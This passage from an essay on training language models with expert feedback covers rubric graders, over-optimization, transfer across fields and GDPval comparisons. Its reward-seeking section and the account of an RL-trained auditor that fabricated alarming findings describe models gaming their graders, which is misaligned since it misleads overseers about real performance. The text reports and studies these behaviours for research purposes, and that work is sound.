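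The rubric runs for stories used about 3,000 expert grades, which implies that direct training would need about 150,000. If a human editor took ten minutes per story, those 150,000 grades would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. A twentieth of that is 1,250 hours, which ten editors working full time could finish in just over three weeks.

### What the comments added

Written comments were more useful than scores. Ye and Benton trained another grader on the same number of expert judgements, but only on the scores. Training against this grader led to over-optimization within 200 steps in every round, even after new scores had realigned the grader with the expert. In a separate test, a grader trained on the comments alone did as well as one trained on both comments and scores. A banker who can explain what is wrong with a memo may therefore be able to provide a good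 training signal, even if they can't say whether the memo deserves 62 or 67.

The comments also had to be about the model's current work. The researchers used the grader from each successive round to train a fresh copy of Qwen. The first-round grader, which had seen only critiques of the untrained model's stories, could not recover the whole gain, but the later graders could. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on early stories, but the later ones remained accurate for longer as the stories changed. It made no difference whether the researchers chose examples for comment at random or chose those on which the grader seemed least certain.

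Ye and Benton also looked for a way to predict whether a grader would be good enough without running the training. For a small training step, they derive

change in expert's score ≈ η × average of (expert's score × grader's advantage)

where η is the size of the step and the advantage comes from the grader's scores. If the two judges tend to prefer the same answers, the average is positive and the expert's score should rise.

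The approximation was too optimistic, mostly predicting improvement even when the expert's score was falling. One likely reason is that a story can get worse much more suddenly than it can get better. In one run, the expert's score dropped sharply when the stories became extremely long and began to switch between languages. A grader can match an expert's judgement of ordinary stories and still fail to detect the kind of failure that ruins training.

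When Ye and Benton continued training directly on the expert's own scores past the gains of 39 and 18 points, even these models' outputs collapsed into a narrow range, and the researchers had to choose a stopping point by hand. The "maximum" is therefore the best result they judged usable, and a method that preserved variety might have improved the models further.

The experiment shows that a judge's standards can be transferred efficiently to a weaker model. It can't show a model surpassing its judge, because the judge was the stronger model throughout. Each task had only one judge, so the results don't test the effect of pooling, and the researchers ran each method only once or twice. They also didn't have the expert grade plans written by actual researchers, so an 18-point gain on a scale that mentions median and world-class researchers does not establish that Haiku's plans were as good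 as theirs.

### Specialists who graded about 100 examples

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) used feedback from human specialists in a study by the investment company Vanguard, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They trained a small model to rewrite a user's question before a search engine looked for documents that answered it. The specialists graded about 100 rewritten questions on whether the retrieved documents contained the answer, and explained their grades. The researchers turned these explanations into a rubric with four criteria: whether the rewrite kept the question's meaning, kept its names and numbers, made it more specific, and was well formed.

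During training, a language model scored every rewrite from 0 to 2 on each criterion. The researchers first checked that these scores ranked strong and weak rewrites as the specialists had. They then combined the rubric with an automatic measure of how well the search had worked:

reward = a × search score + (1 − a) × rubric score

The number a sets the balance between the two. Bansal, Amer and colleagues wanted a reward with many possible values because a pass-or-fail reward teaches nothing when every attempt gets the same result. If a model succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts and makes G attempts at a question, the chance that all of them pass or all of them fail is

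pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

With p at 10% and eight attempts, this comes to 43%. In practice, the pass-or-fail reward differed between attempts for only 6.5% of questions, while the combined reward differed for 44%.

They also report that all eight attempts failed on about 18% of questions. If both figures describe the same run, all eight must have passed on about three-quarters of the questions. The main problem was therefore that the questions were too easy for the model. The combined reward could still teach it which of several successful rewrites was best.

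Compared with pass-or-fail rewards, the combined reward improved search results by up to 6% on how often the top three included an answer, and by up to 6.7% on a measure that also gave credit for ranking the answer higher. Part of the improvement could have come from the more finely graded search score, which needed no specialist, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the experts' judgement.

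The result is also less relevant to finance than its origin suggests. The researchers trained and tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions, a public collection of general-knowledge questions that people had typed into Google. Keeping the names in a question requires almost no knowledge of investment. The study is better evidence that a small amount of human grading can support a long training run than that financial experts can take a model beyond its pretraining data.

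### Training without human preferences

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, came close to testing whether a rubric and a model judge can replace experts entirely. They trained Qwen3-4B, which could already follow instructions, and used a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. They used no human preferences, example stories or stronger teacher model, but they did write the criteria, such as whether the plot was coherent.

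The argument starts from a gap between how well a model judges stories and how well it writes them. The starting model wrote several stories on a topic, compared them in pairs and picked the one it judged best. GPT-5.2, acting as an outside judge, preferred these picks to stories the model had written in a single attempt. The advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one.

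Previous attempts to train on a fixed rubric had stalled early. When Motwani and colleagues tried it, the judge's scores kept rising but the stories soon stopped improving. With training on a single criterion, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

The researchers therefore introduced the criteria one at a time, adding a new one every 100 steps. The model wrote eight stories for each prompt, and the judge compared every pair on each criterion in use. Once there was more than one criterion, the reward for a story was

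½ × win rate on the newest criterion + ½ × average win rate on the earlier ones

A story earned about 0.68 if it beat six of the other seven on the newest criterion and, on average, half of them on the earlier criteria. Because stories are compared with each other, some always score higher than others, however good they all become. Changing the criteria also gives the model less time to exploit weaknesses in any one of them.

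The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. On a separate set of prompts, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for stories from a model trained on a fixed rubric. The trained model also kept 93% of the starting model's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its word choices are, while the fixed-rubric model kept 73%. The loss of variety that ended Ye and Benton's direct training was therefore partly due to the training method.

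Not every judge's ratings showed a clear improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the trained model's stories in 59.2% of direct comparisons, but gave them a slightly lower average score when grading them one at a time against a rubric. Larger models without this training still did better. The trained model won 40% of comparisons with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, up from 12%, and 28% with the 14-billion-parameter version, up from 2%.

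The judge in this experiment had no more knowledge of fiction than the model it was training, so the gains must have come from the model's existing knowledge of good stories, the researchers' criteria, and the model's many attempts. This fits the view that RL makes existing abilities reliable. But it doesn't prove that the starting model would have written equally good stories given enough attempts, because recognising a coherent plot is different from being able to write one.

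The penalty for drifting from the starting model also made a large difference. With it, the trained model won only 50.5% of GPT-5.2's comparisons with the starting model, no better than chance. Ye and Benton's training of Qwen had no such penalty either. A penalty strong enough to keep a model close to its starting point may remove most of the benefit of a good judge.

### Where the medical knowledge came from

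Motwani and colleagues applied the same method to HealthBench, a test that grades answers in health conversations against criteria written by doctors. The method raised the model's score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for training on a fixed rubric and 13.5% for training on the detailed rubric that HealthBench supplies for each question. On a subset of the test where several doctors had approved every criterion, the method raised the score by 25.4%, compared with 10.5% for the question-specific rubrics.

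The researchers drew on doctors' expertise by building their 13 general criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, although they didn't use any doctors' preferences between answers. The model therefore trained on a condensed version of the standards it would later be tested against. This is a reasonable way to teach a model what doctors want from an answer, but a gain on HealthBench can't show that a model would have improved without medical experts.

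In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues distinguish rubrics that draw on the task itself from those that draw on outside knowledge, such as legal statutes or professional guidelines. The first kind might ask whether a story has a clear plot or whether an answer followed the instructions. A developer can write these without a specialist, but the second kind requires one, or at least a text in which specialists have set out their standards.

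Researchers can also have a model learn criteria from preferences instead of writing the criteria themselves. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train one model to write a rubric for each prompt and a second, the judge, to compare two answers using that rubric. Both models receive a reward when the comparison agrees with a recorded preference. The researchers update the judge first and then the rubric writer, because changing both at once made training unstable. On tests of predicting preferences, the pair did 4.7% better on average than earlier methods.

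The expertise then has to come from the preference data. Xu and colleagues used general-purpose data, so their rubrics may predict what most people like in an answer about chest pain but leave out what a cardiologist would notice. The rubric writer would need the cardiologist's own choices between answers to learn those criteria.

### Whether a model can stand in for the expert

Most of these experiments depended on a model grading as an expert would. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that assumption directly in AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

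When a researcher's first scores favoured one of two proposals, researchers from the other pair agreed only 53% of the time. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the text. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only judgements made after discussion and with strong confidence. They built the final test from those judgements where the two proposals' scores differed by at least 2 points on a 5-point scale. This left 92 pairs of proposals, and they estimated that another researcher would agree with the label on 77% of them.

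The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. The others ranged from about 41% upwards, all within the margin of error of a coin toss. That margin is about 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. Fable 5 did better on pairs written for different prompts, agreeing with 69% of the labels. On pairs written for the same prompt, models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered it, despite instructions not to.

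Showing the models examples of the researchers' preferences helped only some of the models. Baig and colleagues read the models' explanations and found that models often used the examples to guess which techniques a particular researcher liked. A grader that learned to do this would reward fashionable methods whether or not they suited the problem.

One of the models near chance was Claude Opus 4.5, which had served as the expert in Ye and Benton's research task. In *TASTE*, models judge which of two proposals is better, while Ye and Benton's expert graded plans for carrying out a given proposal. Despite this difference, the result weakens the assumption that Opus 4.5's scores represent what safety researchers would think. Opus 4.5's scores for Haiku's plans did rise, but human researchers might have seen a smaller improvement or none.

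The low agreement between people also matters for pooling. Suppose that each pair of proposals has a right answer, that every researcher finds it with the same probability q, and that their errors are independent. Two researchers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement rate of 53% implies that q is about 62%. A majority of 25 researchers would then be right about 90% of the time, so a large panel could judge much better than any of its members. But 53% is too close to 50% to rule out chance, and at 50% agreement a panel of any size would be useless. Discussion and filtering for confidence raised agreement without a larger panel, which suggests that a developer may gain more by improving each judgement than by collecting more.

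A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had enough time or resources to give a considered opinion. The researchers did have little time. They spent about six minutes on each proposal working alone and four discussing it. A person who had a day to read the related work might give more reliable labels, and a model that could search the web might predict them better.

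### Judging by preference and judging by results

Agreement with experts is also an uncertain measure of good judgement, because the experts may be wrong. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured research judgement by its results. It set eight open-ended machine-learning problems, such as curating data for pretraining a model. The person or model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding model ran them. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on a single GPU.

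The study recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 beat that standard by reaching comparable scores with 2.3 times less computing. If an expert needed the full 40 hours to reach a score, the model would typically reach it in about 17. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, but all of it is above the human level of 1.

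Silver and Sutton's argument predicts this contrast with *TASTE*. A model that prefers an unpopular experiment scores worse when graded against expert opinion, but better when graded on results if the experiment works. However, the two tests used different models and required different skills. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems where feedback is quick and success is easy to verify. Nobody knows which of the proposals in *TASTE* would have led to better research, so the models may have been right or wrong when they disagreed with the researchers.

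*TasteVal* shows that a model can do better than the best of several specialists at work that involves judgement, at least when it can run experiments and learn from them. The paper doesn't show that expert feedback produced this advantage, because Opus 5.5 had been through many kinds of training and the test measured only the finished model.

### The experiment that is still needed

None of these studies trained a model on the pooled judgements of many human specialists in their own field. InstructGPT was trained on the pooled judgements of contractors on everyday requests, Ye and Benton's experts were single models, and the Vanguard specialists graded about 100 examples. Their results therefore can't show whether feedback from a panel of doctors or lawyers could make a model better than the best person on the panel.

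The 2026 training studies also didn't compare their trained models with the best of many answers from the starting models. That comparison could change how to interpret the gains. Suppose the expert's scores for untrained Qwen's stories followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. A story at least 39 points above the average, the gain from direct training, would turn up about once in 215 attempts. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it would turn up about once in 21,000. The first result would suggest amplification, while the second would mean that the trained model regularly wrote stories that the starting model almost never produced.

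The highest score among thousands in this test would be partly luck. Ye and Benton found that repeated grades of the same story varied by 4 to 5 points, so the expert would need to grade the best stories again. Someone would also have to check that those stories were good in different ways and didn't all rely on the same trick. The starting models in these studies had already been through post-training, so a researcher studying the limits of pretraining would have to test the original base model too.

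These experiments also leave out fields that the pretraining text barely covers. Stories, health advice and general-knowledge questions are all very common in that text. A better test would be to train a model on the unwritten practice of a trade, using specialists' comments on its attempts, and have other specialists who took no part in the training judge the results.

The cost would not be prohibitive. If Ye and Benton's savings also applied to people, recovering most of the gain would take about 1,250 hours of expert time. At $150 an hour, the highest rate in the job postings described earlier, that would cost $187,500, less than 5% of what Mercor was paying its contractors each day by August 2026.

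## Whether the gains spread beyond what the experts covered

At a few hundred thousand dollars per skill, a developer could buy expert feedback on hundreds of kinds of professional work. That would still leave out most of what people do, including tasks that exist at only one company. How far the feedback can take a model therefore depends on whether the model also improves at work no expert graded. If accountants grade its tax returns and radiologists grade its reports on scans, the model might also get better at reviewing insurance claims, or it might improve only at those two tasks.

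To see whether the gains have spread, researchers need a capability profile, which lists the model's scores on many kinds of work. Post-training usually raises scores on the taught tasks, but it can raise or lower the others. In experiments by Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, for example, SFT on mathematics lowered general test scores.

An average score hides the difference. If experts teach a share s of all tasks, and scores rise by g points on those tasks and by h points on the rest, then

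average gain = s × g + (1 − s) × h

Here are three invented cases:

| Share of tasks taught | Gain on taught tasks | Gain on untaught tasks | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 points | 0 | 6 points |
| 20% | 30 points | 9 points | 13.2 points |
| 44% | 30 points | 0 | 13.2 points |

The last two models have the same average, but one has learned something general, while the other was only trained on more tasks. A customer would notice the difference if they brought a task that neither developer had thought of.

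### The argument that skills stay separate

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) takes AI companies' purchases as evidence that their models generalize poorly. A whole supply chain of firms sells these companies practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use. Patel argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't.

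Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The AI researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this answer overlooks that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training program for each small part of their job. The next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist will have some other small task tomorrow.

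Patel considers the reply that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but argues that most jobs depend heavily on knowledge of a particular company and its circumstances.

The companies' spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. It shows that teaching a task directly works better than relying on transfer, but transfer could still be substantial. If a model gained 9 points on a task it wasn't taught, and could gain 30 with lessons, its developer would have good reason to pay for the other 21. The point about company-specific knowledge is stronger, because no developer can buy lessons for every company.

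Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in a November 2025 interview that models generalize far worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practices for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent, and another who practices for 100 hours and also does well. He expects the second student to have the better career, and thinks today's models resemble the first. He also suspects that developers choose training tasks with the benchmarks in mind, perhaps without meaning to, which would help explain why models do better on tests than at work.

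The comparison fits many people's experience with these models, but it doesn't isolate transfer. The second student may do better because of the same talent that let them learn quickly, not because long practice made the first student narrow. A model could need an enormous amount of practice to learn something and still apply it widely.

### The bet on varied training

Patel sets out the opposing case in a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. AI companies are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of different environments will teach models general problem-solving, such as how to keep making progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. On this view, it hardly matters that models need vastly more examples than people do in training, because developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of uses. Experts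 also wouldn't have to cover each company's procedures, because the model could read six months of a company's experience in its context window (the text it can consider at one time) and learn what it needs there.

One theory suggests that varied training should help. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments.

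A much simpler model than theirs gives the intuition. Suppose the log-odds that a model uses a strategy rise in proportion to how much the strategy helps and how long the model trains where it helps. A trick raises the success rate by 30 percentage points in one environment and is useless elsewhere. A general habit, such as checking one's work, raises it by 10 points everywhere. If the developer divides T units of training equally among N environments, then

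push towards the trick = 0.30 × T / N

push towards the habit = 0.10 × T

With one environment, training reinforces the trick three times as strongly as the habit. With three environments, it reinforces them equally, and with 1,000 it reinforces the habit more than 300 times as strongly as any one trick. Each environment may have its own trick, but only that environment's share of the training reinforces it.

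This calculation assumes that the network uses the same habit to check a tax return and a scan report, so that practice at one strengthens the other. If the model learns them as two unrelated routines, the advantage of variety disappears. Much of the disagreement between the narrow and broad views is about how often networks share habits in this way, which the theory can't settle.

A strategy that works everywhere may also be undesirable. The main example in this research is reward-seeking, in which a model infers what its grader rewards and produces that. *Physics of RL* shows in a toy model that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare. On a log-log plot of variety against starting probability, the boundary where it becomes dominant is close to a straight line, so multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor can offset each tenfold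 drop in the starting probability.

If a model trained on expert feedback became reward-seeking, it would do better on almost any graded task, including tasks it had never practiced. The developer would see broad gains, but some of them would come from skill at pleasing graders and would disappear on ungraded work.

Evidence that RL produces reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found signs of it in versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, which has public versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, or the effect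 may be particular to OpenAI's model.

### What has carried over in experiments

RL can improve a model's performance on tasks closely related to those it practiced. The search agent in *KARL* improved on kinds of questions it had not practiced, and models that learned to combine string functions got better at a number puzzle. More recently, in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to question other models and uncover bad behavior that the researchers had planted through hidden instructions. The reward came from a judge's opinion.

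The first two rewards Rosu and Wang tried were a score for how concerning the findings were and a pass or fail for finding the planted behavior. Both failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and they included models with nothing planted so that the auditor would also learn when to report no problem.

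The trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it rarely raised false alarms. The realism of its investigations rose from 4.6 to 14.0, although the reward did not target realism separately. It also did well in a different software setup against harder models, whose bad behavior came from fine-tuning instead of hidden instructions. This is good evidence that the auditor learned more than how to do well in its training exercise. But the new task was still auditing, so this was a much smaller jump than moving to an unrelated field.

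Gains in character traits seem to spread further than gains in professional skills. OpenAI reported that RL on realistic scenarios could make a model more truthful, more open about its own reasoning and more willing to accept correction, and that the improvements spread to several other tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce this with open models. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step, or about 51,000 attempts in all. The traits improved in fields they had left out of training, and the model was also better at keeping its good behavior when prompts told it to play a hostile character.

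The same method had much weaker effects on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their artificial training data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

Even the successful result is weak evidence that expertise spreads, because a model that knows some law and some medicine can apply a lesson about honesty to both without learning any new facts. Feedback from radiologists probably contains both general lessons, such as saying how certain you are, and specialist knowledge, such as what a particular shadow on a lung scan means. Only the general lessons would also apply to a tax return. Specialists' feedback may therefore make a model more careful in many professions but more knowledgeable only in their own.

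### Uneven profiles, then and now

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains an early comparison of a model's scores across subjects before and after RLHF. The company gave the base model and the finished model the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the finished model 74.0%, but scores in individual subjects changed much more. The score rose from about 58% to 72% in Advanced Placement chemistry, an exam for American high-school students, and fell from 90% to about 77% in microeconomics.

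Each of those two changes amounts to eight questions on a 60-question test, so chance could account for part of them. OpenAI also used RLHF on GPT-4 mainly to make it follow instructions and behave safely, so the comparison provides little evidence about what feedback from chemists would do. It suggests only that a modest amount of general feedback in 2023 left the model's knowledge roughly unchanged.

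Today's models have had far more RL, and their abilities are still uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how well coding agents do the company's own research tasks. From August to mid-October 2026, the agents succeeded without human help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

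The two kinds of task may not be equally hard, which could explain some of the large 54-point gap within one company's technical work. If people also find serving code much harder than watching a training run, the gap reflects the difficulty of the work more than the agents' abilities. A fair profile would compare tasks that take a skilled person about the same time.

OpenAI does sort other results by how long the tasks would take a person. Unaided success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures bear on Patel's doubt that practice on short tasks carries over to long ones. Patel saw a hint of this problem when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told him that models can get worse when they serve longer contexts than they trained on, but Patel allowed that this might be reading too much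 into the remark.

At OpenAI, performance improved by about as many points on longer tasks as on shorter ones. But the company may well have trained its models on longer tasks in the meantime, so the improvement need not have carried over from training on shorter ones. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents to do.

### Questions that people find easy

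Models can fail at work so simple that a developer has little reason to hire an expert to teach it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. In one, the model sees a group of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Models from several companies got these questions wrong.

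The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and each was right at least once in every family. When they had to be right consistently across a family, their average fell to 85.8%. A drop of this size is roughly what occasional slips would cause. A model that gets each question right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right

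0.97⁴ ≈ 89%

of the time. Weaker models did far worse on the strict measure. The least consistent was right at least once in nearly every family but reliably right in fewer than one in five.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that it would be surprising for a leading model to get wrong, so their results probably overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Even so, the best models still make some errors, so great skill at mathematics and programming hasn't made them perfectly reliable at tasks like counting mugs. The errors look more like unreliability than a missing ability, at least in the sense that each model could answer some version of every question.

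The gap between people and models on easy text questions has nearly closed. The human score on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions, is 83.7%. Its creators have crossed out their statement that this beats every model, including a version of Claude Fable that scored 81.9%. The human score comes from only nine people, so the two-point difference meant little.

Images remain harder for models. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. That share depends partly on how many questions involved images, but Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. A model that misreads an image will usually reason to a wrong answer.

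### Rewards, pretraining and perception

A low score on an untaught task doesn't prove that skills don't spread, though people often treat it as proof. The score can be low because developers had no way to reward that work, because the pretraining data barely covered it, or because the model misperceives its input, and each cause has a different remedy.

Reinforcement learning needs more than a way to check the answer. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* points out that models have improved slowly at using ordinary websites, although it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item. Patel's explanation is that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it at once from the same starting point. For example, a thousand agents can each add the same missing feature to their own copy of a program, but they can't all go through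 the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them.

Developers get around this by training models on imitation websites. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* says a site typically costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Five hundred would cost $10 million, about what Mercor was paying its contractors every two and a half days in August 2026. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for popular websites, but that conclusion doesn't extend to the private software of thousands of separate companies.

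Nobody can faithfully simulate a court case or an election, and the real result may take months or years. Expert feedback helps most here, because a lawyer can grade many drafts of the same brief, while no court will hear the case twice. But the model then learns from what the lawyer thinks would persuade a judge, so its training is subject to the limits of human judgement.

Slow progress with websites may have other causes. Patel mentions that pretraining includes much less good visual material than text, and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. An agent might click the wrong button because it never practiced on such a page, lacks knowledge of what the button does, or failed to recognize the button.

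Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. To test perception, they can replace the picture with an accurate written description. If the model then counts the mugs correctly, the error came from perception rather than arithmetic. To test for missing knowledge, they can put the relevant manual in the prompt. For example, OpenAI's agents might do much better at serving code with a good guide to the company's internal systems, which public text is unlikely to cover. If neither change helps, researchers can train the model on the task with a reward and see how quickly the score rises. A fast rise would suggest that the model already had most of what it needed and lacked only the training signal.

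### Telling transfer from wider coverage

None of these tests shows whether lessons in one field improve another. For that, a developer would need to control which fields the experts taught. It could take 20 professional fields and divide them at random into two groups of ten. One copy of a model would train on expert feedback in the first group, and another copy would train on the second, with the same number of judgements. Every field would then have a score from a model that had lessons in it and a score from one that hadn't. For each field,

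transfer = gain without lessons in the field / gain with lessons in the field

If lessons in insurance review raised the score by 24 points and lessons in the other group of fields raised it by 6, transfer would be 6/24, or 0.25. The random division matters because a developer choosing the untaught fields by hand might happen to pick ones that resemble the taught ones.

Some of those 6 points might not come from the experts' lessons, since almost any RL can teach a model to finish its answers, follow a format and reason for longer. To measure this, a third copy should get the same amount of training on something unrelated, such as arithmetic puzzles. If it gained 4 points on insurance review, only 2 of the 6 could be attributed to the experts' lessons.

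The developer could also vary the number of fields while keeping the total at 10,000 judgements. One copy of the model might learn from 5,000 judgements in each of two fields, and another from 1,000 in each of ten. If training on more fields helps the model learn general habits, the second copy should do better in fields neither copy was taught. If gains appear only in fields that closely resemble a taught one, the benefit of adding fields is mostly wider coverage.

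Hidden coverage is harder to rule out, because the base model has read about all 20 professions and may have practiced tasks like theirs in earlier training. An invented field would avoid this problem. Lawyers could write a tax code for a fictional country, and researchers could test a model with the code in its prompt, both before and after training it on feedback from experts in other fields. If the model applied the code better after the training, it would have learned something about working with unfamiliar rules. Graders should check the tax owed against a known answer, so that the model couldn't score higher by guessing what they liked.

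Researchers could use the same fictional code to test Sutskever's comparison with people more fairly. They would give newly qualified accountants and the model the same rules and the same corrections on ten practice returns, then measure how much each improved by the eleventh.

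## How trained models compare with working professionals

In some contests, a professional and a model do the same job, and a judge from the same occupation picks the better result without knowing which is which. The best models now win or draw most of these contests when the instructions are complete. If language models could only be average, a deployed model should nearly always lose to someone with many years in the job. However, the best models do much worse when the job depends on context that nobody has written down.

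### Blind comparisons in 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of the same name, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product (GDP). The occupations include lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and film editors, and at least 60% of the work in each is digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each supplied a request, any files needed to carry it out, and a finished product such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan.

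The results cover the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public. Professionals needed an average of 404 minutes per task. Each model attempted every task three times, and three professionals from the relevant occupation compared each attempt with the human version, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The graders could sometimes guess which version came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

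The graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. A first review took them 109 minutes on average, about a quarter as long as doing the job. This is an example of the generation-verification gap, although a grader who spends so much less time on the work may miss mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues found factual errors in only 2% to 3% of the attempts by four leading models, but they relied on the graders' comments, so the count includes only errors the graders noticed.

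The most common complaint was that a model hadn't fully followed the instructions. Appearance also seems to have mattered. Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons for PowerPoint files and 45% for Excel files, but only 14% for plain text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Different occupations produce different file types, so appearance may not explain the whole gap.

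### From under half to about three-quarters

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall score in September 2025, with graders rating its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The version of *GDPval* by Patwardhan and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, reported that the top model had reached roughly 74%.

Using 50% as the line for parity sets it too low, because the model's score counts ties as well as wins. If a model and a professional were equally good and graders called 20% of comparisons a tie, each would win 40%, and the model would score 60%. The model's actual score of 74% is 14 points above that. The professional won outright in only 26% of comparisons, so the model won more often than it lost unless at least 48% were ties.

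OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gives that model a score of 84.9% but doesn't specify whether professionals made the comparisons. OpenAI also has an automated grader, which agreed with professionals 66% of the time in the original study. The 74% is therefore the latest figure clearly based on human judgement.

Even a high score doesn't mean that a model can replace the professional, because someone has to check its work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time needed if a professional tries the model once and redoes the job whenever the result isn't good enough:

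expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × time to do the job

GPT-5 won 39% of the time and took about 4 minutes. Adding 109 minutes for review and a 61% chance that the professional must do the 404-minute task anyway gives an expected time of 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, only 11% less than working without the model. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, so using it would have made the professional slower. With a 74% win rate and the same review time, the total would fall to about 218 minutes.

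All of these scores compare a model with one professional per task. They are good evidence that models exceed the average of their training text, since an ordinary legal document on the web is presumably worse than one by a lawyer with 14 years' experience. They don't show whether a model can beat the best lawyer whose writing or judgements went into its training, which is harder.

### Public tasks and rankings between models

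Developers can also train models on the 220 public tasks or similar ones. Mercor runs an extended version of GDPval and lists models' scores on both versions.

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's extended version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | −13.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | −22.7 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | −24.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | −25.6 points |
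| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | −27.4 points |

Harder tasks would lower every model's score, so the drop alone doesn't show that developers trained on the public tasks. The change in ranking is more suspicious: Fable 5 scores lowest on the public tasks and highest on the extended version, which could happen if the other models had more exposure to the public tasks during training. However, Mercor sells expert-made tasks to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that an older set is no longer a useful test.

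Another variant, GDPval-AA, comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis and uses the same tasks to rank models against each other. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026) gives that model a score of 1633 on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model in different units:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's score − B's score)/400))

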